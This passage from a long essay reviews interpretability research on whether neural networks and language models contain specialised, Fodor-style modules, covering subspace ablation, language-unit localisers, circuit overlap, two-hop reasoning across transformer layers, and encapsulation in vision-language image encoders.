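Saha and colleagues also used ordinary regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and did the same for colour. The motion direction predicted the signal well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Reading information from a subspace therefore does not show that the network depends on it, which is why they also needed to remove the subspaces. The effect of removal grew with the size of the subspace and levelled off at around 15 to 20 dimensions.

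Tasks with shared requirements did not separate. The comparison between DM1 and a version in which the network had to ignore a second set of stimuli scored close to zero (at most 0.048), as did the comparisons between tasks with and without a delay. These results fit the shared motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found, although their analysis is more direct evidence of reuse than a failure to separate two tasks.

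### Content and style in vision models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in existing vision models, one for content (the objects and their layout) and one for style (texture, colours and artistic rendering). They redrew each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 images. They then trained a map to bring images with the same content close together in one subspace and images with the same style close together in the other.

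They tested the map on 100 new photographs, each rendered in 100 new styles, so every image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For a watercolour of a harbour, the 99 nearest images in the style subspace should be watercolours of other scenes, and the 99 nearest in the content subspace should be the same harbour in other styles.

The style ratio was the share of correct matches in the style subspace divided by the share in the content subspace, so a ratio of 1 would mean no separation. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, regrouping the units alone gave a ratio of 1.1. A rotation raised it to 7.2 and a general linear map to 16.1. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the other vision models showed the same pattern, but the ResNet family's ratios stayed close to 1 even with a general linear map.

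The separation depended on real differences between the images. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the labels for content and style, the ratios in Swin-Base fell to about 1. They also tried to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category, which should be impossible because the content determines the category, and they found no double dissociation.

However, these tests locate information in a model without measuring how the model uses it. Saha and colleagues removed subspaces and measured the effect on performance only in recurrent networks. Their experiments on vision and language models used retrieval, the search for nearest images or sentences, although they write in their abstract that content and style "dissociate under subspace ablation" and make the same claim about syntax and semantics in language models.

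The distinction matters because their motion direction held accurate information that the network barely needed, and the same might be true of a style subspace. Saha and colleagues suggest the next experiment, which is to remove the content subspace from a vision model and see whether it stops recognising objects but can still judge textures. Until someone does this, the vision results show that content and style are easy to separate in the model's activity, but not whether the model processes them separately.

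Comparisons with the brain give the subspaces some independent support. When people looked at photographs, the style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace better predicted activity in areas involved in recognising objects. This makes it less likely that the division is an accident of the training images. But the evidence is correlational, so it cannot replace an intervention on the model.

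### Chosen functions and untrained networks

In all the work on masks and subspaces, researchers choose the functions in advance. Saha and colleagues looked for motion and colour because they had built the experiment around them. Their method can show that a proposed division works, but it does not search for the division that best describes the network. The large shared remainder in the motion and colour networks may contain further parts that nobody has looked for. The method has also not yet been extended to more than two functions at once.

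Driscoll and colleagues relied less on such choices. They knew the tasks, but they found the ring by studying how the activity changed over time. The clustering studies did not need a list of functions, but without one it was very hard to tell what the clusters were for.

A division found in a trained network may also have been there before training. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes studies in which units in networks with random weights responded selectively to faces or to the number of items in an image. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites reports that random networks can do some image classification. A unit that prefers faces is therefore not enough to show that a network learned a specialised system for them.

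Filan and colleagues dealt with this by comparing trained networks with untrained ones. *Challenging the Classical View* also includes untrained networks, which did not get better at recognizing identity and expression from layer to layer. Saha and colleagues report controls with random maps and shuffled labels, but none with random weights.

This omission matters little for the recurrent networks, because an untrained network cannot do the tasks and so has no accuracy to lose. It matters more for content and style. Colour and texture differ strongly between a watercolour and a photograph, and random filters would pass on some of that difference. An untrained Swin-Base might already keep style partly separate from content, and without testing one we can't tell how much of the ratio of 16.1 is due to training.

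## Do language models contain specialised parts?

Fodor treated language as an input system and assigned reasoning to the central systems. A language model does both, since it can choose the right form of a verb, add two numbers and say how a character in a story feels. In the human brain, language and reasoning depend on largely different areas. Several research groups have used methods from neuroscience to test whether language models are divided similarly.

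### The language network in the human brain

The human language network is a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe these areas as strongly interconnected, selective for language and causally important for it. They respond to both spoken and written words, but not to sums, music or computer code.

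Evidence from brain injuries supports this picture. People with damage confined to these areas have great trouble with language, but most can still do arithmetic, reason and work out what somebody else believes. Other networks seem to support those abilities. The multiple demand network becomes active during many kinds of difficult task, including mathematics and logic, and the theory of mind network becomes active when people think about beliefs and feelings.

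The areas of the brain's language network respond to both grammar and word meaning, and nobody has reliably separated the two by voxel, the smallest volume that a scan measures.

Some neuroscientists dispute parts of this account. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) mention, in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, some critics who think it relies too heavily on scans and others who question the distinction between the form of language and its use.

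The language network has at least three of Fodor's marks: a narrow domain, its own circuitry and a characteristic pattern of breakdown. None of these findings bears on encapsulation, because a system with its own circuitry could still draw on everything a person knows. The theory of mind network fits Fodor's account less well, since he expected no such specialisation in the central systems, and is closer to what Cosmides and Tooby predicted. Similarly, a specialised part for grammar in a language model would fit Fodor's account, whereas separate parts for different kinds of reasoning would go beyond it.

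### Sentences against non-words

Neuroscientists define the language network by what it does, so they find it with a test called a localiser. A person reads ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words, such as "lut ree umly lond", while a scanner records brain activity. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences count as the language network.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same test on 18 language models. Each model processed 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. For every unit at the output of every layer, the researchers calculated a t-value, which compares the difference between two averages with the amount of random variation:

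t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. Suppose a unit's activation averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.9 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both conditions. The denominator is about 0.055, so t is about 5.5. The units with the highest t-values count as the model's language units. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains about 1,310.

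AlKhamissi and colleagues then ablated the language units in ten models and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random units. Before ablation, all the models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating 1% of units did much more damage when they were language units than when they were random. Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" without its language units, but still completed the sentence correctly without the random ones.

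Removing even the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Models lost much more of their ability to judge whether a sentence was acceptable, or whether its tone was positive, than of their ability to tell whether a passage answered a question.

Like the human language network, the language units also responded most strongly to real sentences and least to scrambled non-words, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. They responded less to equations and computer code than to ordinary language, as the human network does. When the researchers used only a small share of a model's units to predict activity in the human language network, the language units predicted it better than randomly chosen ones.

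### Did the damage spare anything else?

A double dissociation would require that damaging language units spares reasoning and that damaging reasoning units spares language. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, then ablated the units this selected and tested the models on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. Only three of ten models lost more performance on the harder problems than they did after random damage.

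To find units for theory of mind, they contrasted stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Ablating these units had the expected effect in four of ten models. The evidence for both kinds of unit was therefore much less consistent than for language units, though the study used only one test for each ability and no model with more than 13 billion parameters.

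Damaging the language units also impaired other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that the human dissociation between language and other abilities "is not evident in LLMs", because a model that cannot understand its input cannot do any task presented in words.

This is weaker evidence against a language module than it seems. If Fodor is right, a listener who lost the language input system would also fail every test given aloud, however well the central systems worked. Neurologists avoid the problem by giving patients sums in digits or puzzles in pictures. A language model receives both digits and words as tokens, but "132 − 129 =" requires very little grammar. If a model could still solve bare sums after losing the units it needs to read a sentence, that would be good evidence the two abilities are separate.

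Hanna and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance. They suspect that the localiser selected these units because their activations were so large. If so, ablating them would badly impair the model whether or not they had anything to do with language.

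Size alone cannot explain the selection, however, because the t-value adjusts for it. If every activation of the unit in the example were 20 times as large, the standard deviations and the difference between the averages would also be 20 times as large, and t would still be 5.5. The objection still applies to an outlier that does respond somewhat more reliably to sentences. It would be among the selected units, and setting it to zero would do far more damage than its role in language explains. The random control does not rule this out, because a random sample of 1% would contain few outliers.

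### Circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning

Ablation can show that a model needs certain units for a task, but not that those units are enough to do it. Hanna and colleagues therefore searched for circuits. They define a circuit as the smallest set of connections between a model's components that can do a task while everything else receives misleading information.

In one task, the model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and has to prefer "are" to "is". The experimenter also runs the model on "The key on the cabinet" and records its activity. Then the model processes the original sentence again, but every connection outside the proposed circuit carries the recorded activity instead. If the circuit contains all the important connections, the model should still prefer "are". The measure of success is

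faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If the full model scores 0.8, the corrupted model −0.6 and the circuit 0.6, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.6 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.86. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

They did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half the tasks tested formal competence, which *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* defines as the computations that take place in the human language network. These tasks included verb agreement, the plurals of invented words, and knowing that a rose is a flower. The other half tested functional competence, the use of language together with reasoning or knowledge of the world, such as keeping track of which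 box holds the apple.

If models had a single language network, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with one another and few with the circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. If each circuit had 100 connections, two formal circuits would share about 26, and a formal and a functional circuit about 20. By this measure, the models had no unified network for language.

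Hanna and colleagues got a different answer from a second test, in which they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits also did better on one another's tasks. Two circuits might therefore share few connections but have the most important ones in common, which a simple count would miss because it gives every connection equal weight. Alternatively, a model might have several routes that do roughly the same work.

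The overlap between two grammatical tasks also depends on how similar they are. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selects the 1% of units that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and reports that different kinds of agreement share units. Agreement and knowing that roses are flowers are less similar tasks, although the human language network handles both.

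### Larger models and 46 tasks

The strongest evidence for specialisation comes from larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Nobody had assigned parts of these models to the four domains in advance.

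Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed in one detail and so had different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron in the small networks that follow attention, Han and colleagues calculated

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "The keys on the table" and 0.5 after "The key on the table". If its gradient is 0.3, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. A neuron with the same difference in activation but no effect on the verb would have a score of zero.

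Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of the neurons selected for either, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. An algorithm that grouped the tasks using only this overlap nearly recovered the four domains.

They then damaged the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

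| Neurons selected for a task in | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Damaging neurons from the other three domains also reduced accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Language and reasoning therefore show a double dissociation, which AlKhamissi and colleagues had not found in smaller models. The evidence here is weakest for social reasoning, where the result was not statistically significant.

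Tasks in one domain often use similar words, which could explain why they share neurons. Han and colleagues tested this partly with GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks but could represent the meanings of the words in them. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. Han and colleagues also found that similarity between prompts did not fully explain the overlap. Some shared neurons may also simply promote numbers or words for feelings, since most arithmetic tasks end in a number and several social tasks end in an emotion.

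### What the swapped activations leave in place

The size of these effects depends on how Han and colleagues damaged the neurons. In the main experiment, they gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative prompt for the task being tested, rather than switching it off.

This method can miss neurons that the model needs for a task. Suppose a neuron that helps the model process grammar has an activation of 1.3 for both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Swapping one value for the other changes nothing, so the model adds as well as before, even if it needs the neuron to add. The swap shows whether a neuron carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, but it doesn't remove what the neuron contributes to both.

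Han and colleagues also tried other methods on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. When they replaced each language neuron's activation with its average, scores fell by 6.2 points on other language tasks and 0.6 points elsewhere. For formal reasoning neurons, the losses were 8.0 and 0.6 points. These results confirm the double dissociation with a method that does not share the problem, although the losses are much smaller. For physical and social reasoning, the losses within the domain were only 1.8 and 1.9 points, compared with 0.6 elsewhere.

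The separation also weakened as more neurons were included. With the top 5% in the same model and the original swapping method, accuracy fell by 43 points within a domain and by about 17 points in the others. A small set of neurons is quite selective but accounts for a limited part of each ability, and enlarging the set increases its effect but makes it much less selective. This suggests a specialised core that merges gradually into shared machinery, without the sharp boundary people usually imagine around a module.

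Even the core is less unified than the word suggests, because most of the neurons that matter for one task are different from those that matter for another task in the same domain. If two tasks each had 1,000 selected neurons, they would share about 230 at an overlap of 12.9% and about 60 at an overlap of 3.0%.

### Reading a sentence and choosing a word

The two studies probably identified different things as language units, which would explain why damage to those units ruined everything in one study and almost nothing except language in the other.

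The localiser compares sentences with nonsense, so it can pick out any unit that helps a model process a sentence. Han and colleagues calculated their scores only at the last position before the answer, using pairs of nearly identical prompts. The language neurons they found help the model choose between "is" and "are", or between "boy" and "boys". After damage to these neurons, models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason.

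The social tasks confirm that the language neurons are not responsible for reading in general. A model has to understand "Ali lauded Wei in front of the class" before it can say that Wei feels proud, yet damage to the language neurons hardly affected performance on such tasks.

Fodor's input system for language takes in the sound of speech and identifies the sentence. The neurons in this study instead give an answer the right grammatical form. They may well form a specialised part, but its function is closer to speaking than to hearing. The units from the localiser are better candidates for an input system, but no test of them has yet separated reading from everything that depends on it.

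Brains might separate functions partly to save energy, because activity in fewer neurons uses less. Nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons, so saving energy cannot be the only reason for specialisation. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent calculations from interfering with one another and training on one ability from damaging another. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Training text may also encourage specialisation, since computer code and stories about people's feelings usually appear in different documents.

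The comparison with the brain also goes further than the evidence allows. Many of the 46 tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner, so the match with four human brain networks rests partly on assumptions about which networks those tasks would activate.

### A separate test with English and Chinese

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, although it tries to separate two languages rather than language and thought. It describes a search for neurons selective for English or Chinese in 17 models, using scores that also combine activations with gradients. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but only five models showed a full double dissociation, in which ablating the English neurons also reliably harmed English more than Chinese.

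A combined measure was positive in all 17 models, because it adds the two effects. Suppose damaging the Chinese neurons raises the error on Chinese by 0.5 more than the error on English, while damaging the English neurons raises the error on English by 0.1 less than the error on Chinese. The sum is 0.4, which looks like specialisation even though damaging the English neurons harmed Chinese more than English. The method for scoring neurons also affected which language appeared to have its own, and how clearly.

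An average over many tasks and models can hide the same kind of asymmetry. Han and colleagues guard against this by reporting results separately for each model and domain. All six models showed greater damage within domains than across them.

### Syntax and meaning

All these studies looked for specialised units or connections. Saha and colleagues instead used rotations and more general linear maps to ask whether language models keep syntax and meaning in separate subspaces, although no one has separated the two in the voxels of the human language network.

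They trained their maps on 3,900 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and on new sentences that had the same grammar but different content. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same grammar as "Humans sweat through pores on their skin when exercising". They then tested the maps on 627 other sentences. In the syntax test, a sentence had to be nearer in the syntax subspace to the one sentence with the same grammar than to 70 paraphrases. In the meaning test, it had to be nearer to a paraphrase than to sentences with the same grammar.

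The score for syntax was

(success in the syntax subspace − success in the meaning subspace) / success in the syntax subspace

If the syntax subspace found the right sentence 80% of the time and the meaning subspace 5% of the time, the score would be about 0.94. The score for meaning worked the same way. For one of the small models they tested, the results were:

| How they divided the activity | Syntax | Meaning |
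|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| General linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Dividing the units separated syntax from meaning only weakly, but a rotation was enough to separate them strongly. The subspaces may, however, capture something simpler than syntax and meaning, such as shared words. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share many words. Sentences with the same grammar can share words too. For example, the sentences about the whales and the humans both contain "through", "on their" and "when". As with the vision models, the researchers did not remove the subspaces to test whether a model could lose its grammar but keep its grasp of meaning.

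The meaning subspace predicted activity in the human language network better than the syntax subspace did, and the model's full activity predicted it best. This fits the idea that the language network handles both meaning and syntax. Brains could still separate the two along directions that can't be seen in any single voxel, since each voxel combines the activity of many neurons.

### Components smaller than a module

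Researchers can also search for specialised parts through parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Many sets of components would satisfy this, so the method also requires that each component be simple and that the network need only a few of them for any one input.

A layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights is enough to show how this works:

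output₁ = 3x₁ + x₂

output₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

The function with output₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and output₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ can be split into two components. The first adds 2x₁ + 2x₂ to both outputs. The second adds x₁ − x₂ to output₁ and subtracts the same amount from output₂. Each component is simple because it depends on only one direction in the inputs and changes the outputs along only one direction.

If the two inputs are always equal, as in (1, 1), the second component contributes nothing and the first gives the correct answer, (4, 4). If they are always opposite, as in (1, −1), only the second component matters, and it gives (2, −2). A network that receives both kinds of input needs only one component for each input, but both components use all four weights, so a mask that keeps or removes whole weights could not separate them.

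One could also put the two weights from x₁ in one component and the two weights from x₂ in another. This split is just as simple and has the same sum, but the input (1, 1) would need both components. The requirement to use as few components as possible therefore favours the first split, though it would favour the second if the network only received inputs such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). So the best decomposition depends on the inputs as well as the weights, and a part that looks separate on one set of texts may not on another.

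In a toy network like this one, the experimenter can work out the right components by hand and check whether a method finds them. For a language model, there is no known set of right components to check against. One could still remove a component and see which abilities suffered, as with neurons and subspaces.

A component that reads one direction and writes another is much smaller than anything Fodor called a module. It might detect that a noun is plural, or make a plural verb more likely. A parser would need many such components working together. To find a module, researchers would have to show that some components depend heavily on one another and can be removed together without much harm to other abilities.

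A traced circuit is bigger, but its boundary is set by a task. The verb-agreement circuits that Hanna and colleagues found contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and their circuits for naming an object's colour contained 3.00%. Each circuit runs from the words of the prompt to the answer, so it includes general-purpose parts that other tasks may also use. It also covers only what the task requires. Fodor's language system would handle agreement, word order and every other part of grammar, so a circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" would at most be one path through it.

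## Is any part of a network closed off from what the rest knows?

The specialised neurons that researchers have found in language models may not be encapsulated. Ablation does not test for encapsulation, because removing a part shows which abilities need it, not what information it can use.

### A test for encapsulation

In a network, Fodor's limit on data would mean that some component computes its result without information that the network represents elsewhere. Other processes must be able to use that information, and access to it would have to change the component's result. A pocket calculator is not encapsulated from the weather, because it has no information about the weather and such information would not change its sums.

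An experimenter can test whether a component is closed off by giving it the same stimulus twice, changing what the rest of the network represents, and measuring the component's output before later stages revise it. Suppose a speech network processes the same unclear recording of "bear" or "pear" after a description of an orchard and again after a description of a zoo. If the component that identifies words gives "bear" a probability of 0.6 both times, but the network's final probability for "bear" rises from 0.07 to 0.97, the component is closed to information about the setting. If the component's own probability rises in the same way, it is open to that information. If nothing changes at any stage, the experiment is uninformative because the network may never have represented the setting.

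The experimenter must separately check whether the missing information is relevant. One way is to copy it straight into the component and see whether the output changes. A change shows that the information was relevant, but without one it could still be relevant, because the component may be unable to read information in that form.

### One-way flow in a transformer

In a transformer, layer 5 can use what layers 1 to 4 computed at the same position and, through attention, what they computed at earlier positions. It cannot use anything from layer 20 at any position. Higher layers can affect lower ones only through the token the model produces, which enters at the first layer as part of the text and carries very little of what layer 20 represented.

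The lower layers of any standard transformer cannot use what the higher layers compute. In this respect a transformer resembles Merge, a model of human listeners in which activity never flows back from words to sounds. This follows from the transformer's design, so no experiment is needed to establish it. But an experiment can show whether the missing information is relevant, and questions that require two facts are a good test.

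### Facts that arrive too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity, because he connects the two facts without appearing in the question. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can produce the words "John Lennon", which then become input to the first layer, but if it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps in one pass through its layers.

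In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions and tested six models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. They discarded questions that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it gave both facts correctly when prompted for each separately.

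The researchers copied the model's activity at the word "Imagine" into another prompt to find out when it identified the bridge entity. The second prompt led the model to describe whatever that activity represented. This revealed the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last word of the question. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed.

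A delay of three layers could matter if the model stores the fact about Lennon's wife in, say, layer 10. That layer can still supply her name if the model identifies Lennon at layer 8, but not if it identifies him at layer 11, because the computation has already passed layer 10.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call back-patching. They recorded activity at a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer while the model processed the same question again. This adds no outside information, but lets the early layers use what the later ones have computed. At least one such transfer produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position in the text.

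Back-patching also tests whether what the early layers lacked was relevant to their work. The model represented the bridge entity, and its later layers could use it. Moving later activity to an earlier layer often changed the result, so the early layers had lacked something that would have helped them.

The success rates may include some accidental rescues, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and for some questions the disturbance may have pushed the model towards the right answer by chance. The copied activity also contains everything the later layer computed, not only the name of the performer. In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on average in failures than in successes, so lateness cannot explain every failure.

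Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give another reason for doubt. They taught four models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the facts and could combine them step by step in writing, but when they had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born without writing anything first, they did no better than chance. If models stored facts in random layers, the fact needed first would be in the earlier layer about half the time, so the models should have answered about half of the questions correctly.

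Balesni and colleagues then forced the facts into the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second. The model still failed to combine them. Rewarding it for representing the bridge entity partway through did not help either. However, models could combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training, so they are not generally unable to take two steps.

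### Why the upper layers fail

A model may also fail to combine two facts because its upper layers never learned to look up the second one. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on some questions that combined two of them. The model learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had already served as the second step in a training question. It failed when that fact had appeared in training only on its own, even though the model could recall it.

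Their explanation is that the lower layers find the answer to a one-step question, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did with such questions. Two-step questions require the upper layers to combine the bridge entity with a relation, such as "birthplace", which they had not learned to do for facts that the lower layers normally handled.

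The upper layers thus have the bridge entity but cannot use a fact that the lower layers can retrieve. In effect, the lower layers have a private database, as Fodor's modules do. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that the upper layers could retrieve those facts too. The model then answered the kinds of question it had failed before.

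Passing information through a network's layers a second time does not always work. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-step training example. An ordinary transformer and one that reused its layers answered almost none of them. A new design fed the bridge entity into the second pass in the form the first layer uses for words. Two of its three versions succeeded almost perfectly when training rewarded only the final answer. When training rewarded predicting every token, as in ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts.

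The form of the returned information and the training therefore both matter. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports another method that matches the accuracy of written reasoning on two-hop questions without writing the steps out as an ordinary answer would.

Models may also reach an answer without working through the steps in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined questions with up to four steps. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, they could first decode the final answer at layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity only at layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. They did not find this reversal in two-step questions, so it does not contradict the order that Biran and colleagues observed.

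A model can also get the right answer through a shortcut. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might answer the United States only because her name and the country often occur together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues guard against this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

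Most of these experiments used small or outdated models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. A larger model might store a fact in several layers and retrieve it early enough to use it. But in a standard transformer of any size, early layers cannot use the results of later ones within the same forward pass.

### How much context gets in

Even the early layers can use earlier text. In "The zoologist spent the night in a cave and caught a bat", attention in the first layer at "bat" can already use the word "cave". But it has only the separate words, because no earlier layer has combined them. In layer 10, attention at "bat" can use what the previous nine layers computed from all the preceding text.

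The first layer therefore has roughly the access that Fodor allowed the mental lexicon. It can use an association between "cave" and "bat", but not the meaning of the sentence. Higher layers gradually gain access to more of that meaning. If a prompt begins by stating that every bat in the story is made of wood, most of the model can use this when processing "bat" many sentences later.

In models that process text from left to right, the activity at one position cannot depend on later text. In the Warrens' sentence "The *eel is on the axle", no layer can use "axle" at the position of the missing sound. When the model reaches "axle", it can infer that the earlier word was probably "wheel", but this doesn't change the activity at the gap.

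A model may not use information even when its architecture makes that information available. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those statements. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored only about 50%, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

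By contrast, Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two invented facts when both were in the prompt. Training may explain the different results, since this team started with finished models such as GPT-4o and trained them further. In either case, failing to use available text is not encapsulation, because the model still has access to the text.

### Image encoders

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, contain something much closer to an input system. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the text. In the usual design, the encoder never receives the text, so its output for a given picture does not depend on the question or on what the language model has learned.

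Suppose a blurred photograph shows a large cat, and the prompt includes the fact that it was taken at a zoo's puma enclosure. The language model represents this fact and can use it to answer. The fact is also highly relevant to identifying the cat, but it cannot affect the image encoder, which has only the image and what it learned about images in training.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found that leading models of the time often failed to report what was in a picture when it was unusual. They altered familiar subjects, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked the models to count. The models averaged 17.05% accuracy across seven kinds of picture, including animals, logos, game boards and optical illusions.

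*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) compared counting accuracy on ordinary and altered pictures. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Most of the models' wrong answers were the number that would have been right for the ordinary version.

In a model with a separate encoder, the language model's knowledge cannot change how the encoder processes the picture, even though these mistakes look like cognitive penetration. The encoder might have learned that this logo has three stripes, in which case the expectation belongs to its own database. Or the encoder might represent four stripes and the language model might still answer three. By Fodor's rule, encapsulation fails only if information from outside the system affects processing inside it, so neither case counts against encapsulation.

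A language model could overrule the encoder by giving too much weight to what is usual. Suppose the encoder's output favours four stripes over three by 4 to 1, but the language model has learned that three are 99 times as likely. Bayes' rule then gives four stripes a probability of

4 / (4 + 99) ≈ 0.04

This would be reasonable if the pictures were badly blurred, but people count the altered details almost perfectly, so the pictures must contain much stronger evidence.

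Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether a probe can read the right number from the encoder's output. Alzahrani and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They found that the models' activations partly contained the visual information needed for the right answer, and that when models gave a biased answer, they attended less to the details they were counting. Increasing attention to the relevant regions reduced the bias.

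In a model with a separate encoder, the language model gets all its information about an altered picture from that encoder, so the encoder must have passed on any evidence found at a later stage. This suggests that the language model is responsible for at least some of the mistakes. But the evidence in the activations was only partial, so the encoder may have lost some details too.

Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when they removed the backgrounds. Without a familiar setting, the models may have been less likely to recall the usual number, but the result does not show which part of the model recalled it. Accuracy also rose to about 40% as the models wrote longer reasoning, then fell as it grew longer still.

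Written reasoning lets a language model use the encoder's output again, but it does not change that output. The encoder would need a new image to produce a different output. A system could enlarge part of the picture and submit the enlarged part, just as a person can move closer to see something better. Firestone and Scholl would not count this as cognitive penetration.

### Illusions and mixed models

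Results from optical illusions are harder to interpret in these models than in people. A model may answer that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal because it compared them correctly, or because it recognised a famous figure and repeated what textbooks say about it. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by drawing the same figure with lines of different lengths, because a model that relies on the textbook answer will still give that answer.

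Fodor's evidence that human vision is closed to some beliefs was that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even when people know the lines are equal. If an image encoder represented the equal lines as unequal, adding "the lines are equal" to the prompt could not correct it, because the encoder receives no input from the prompt. We already know this from the wiring, so the persistence of the illusion would not be new evidence of encapsulation. Testing whether the encoder has the illusion at all would be more informative.

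Other models turn a picture into tokens and process them together with the words, starting at the first layer. If such a model works strictly from left to right, text can affect how every layer processes the picture, but only if it comes before the picture. Later text cannot change the activity at the picture's positions, although it can affect how later positions use that activity.

The test at the start of this section would be worth running on these models. An experimenter could put different statements before the same picture and measure whether the early layers represent the picture differently. The wiring allows the statements to affect those layers but does not guarantee that they will, so the result would depend on what the model had learned.

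### Is this what Fodor meant?

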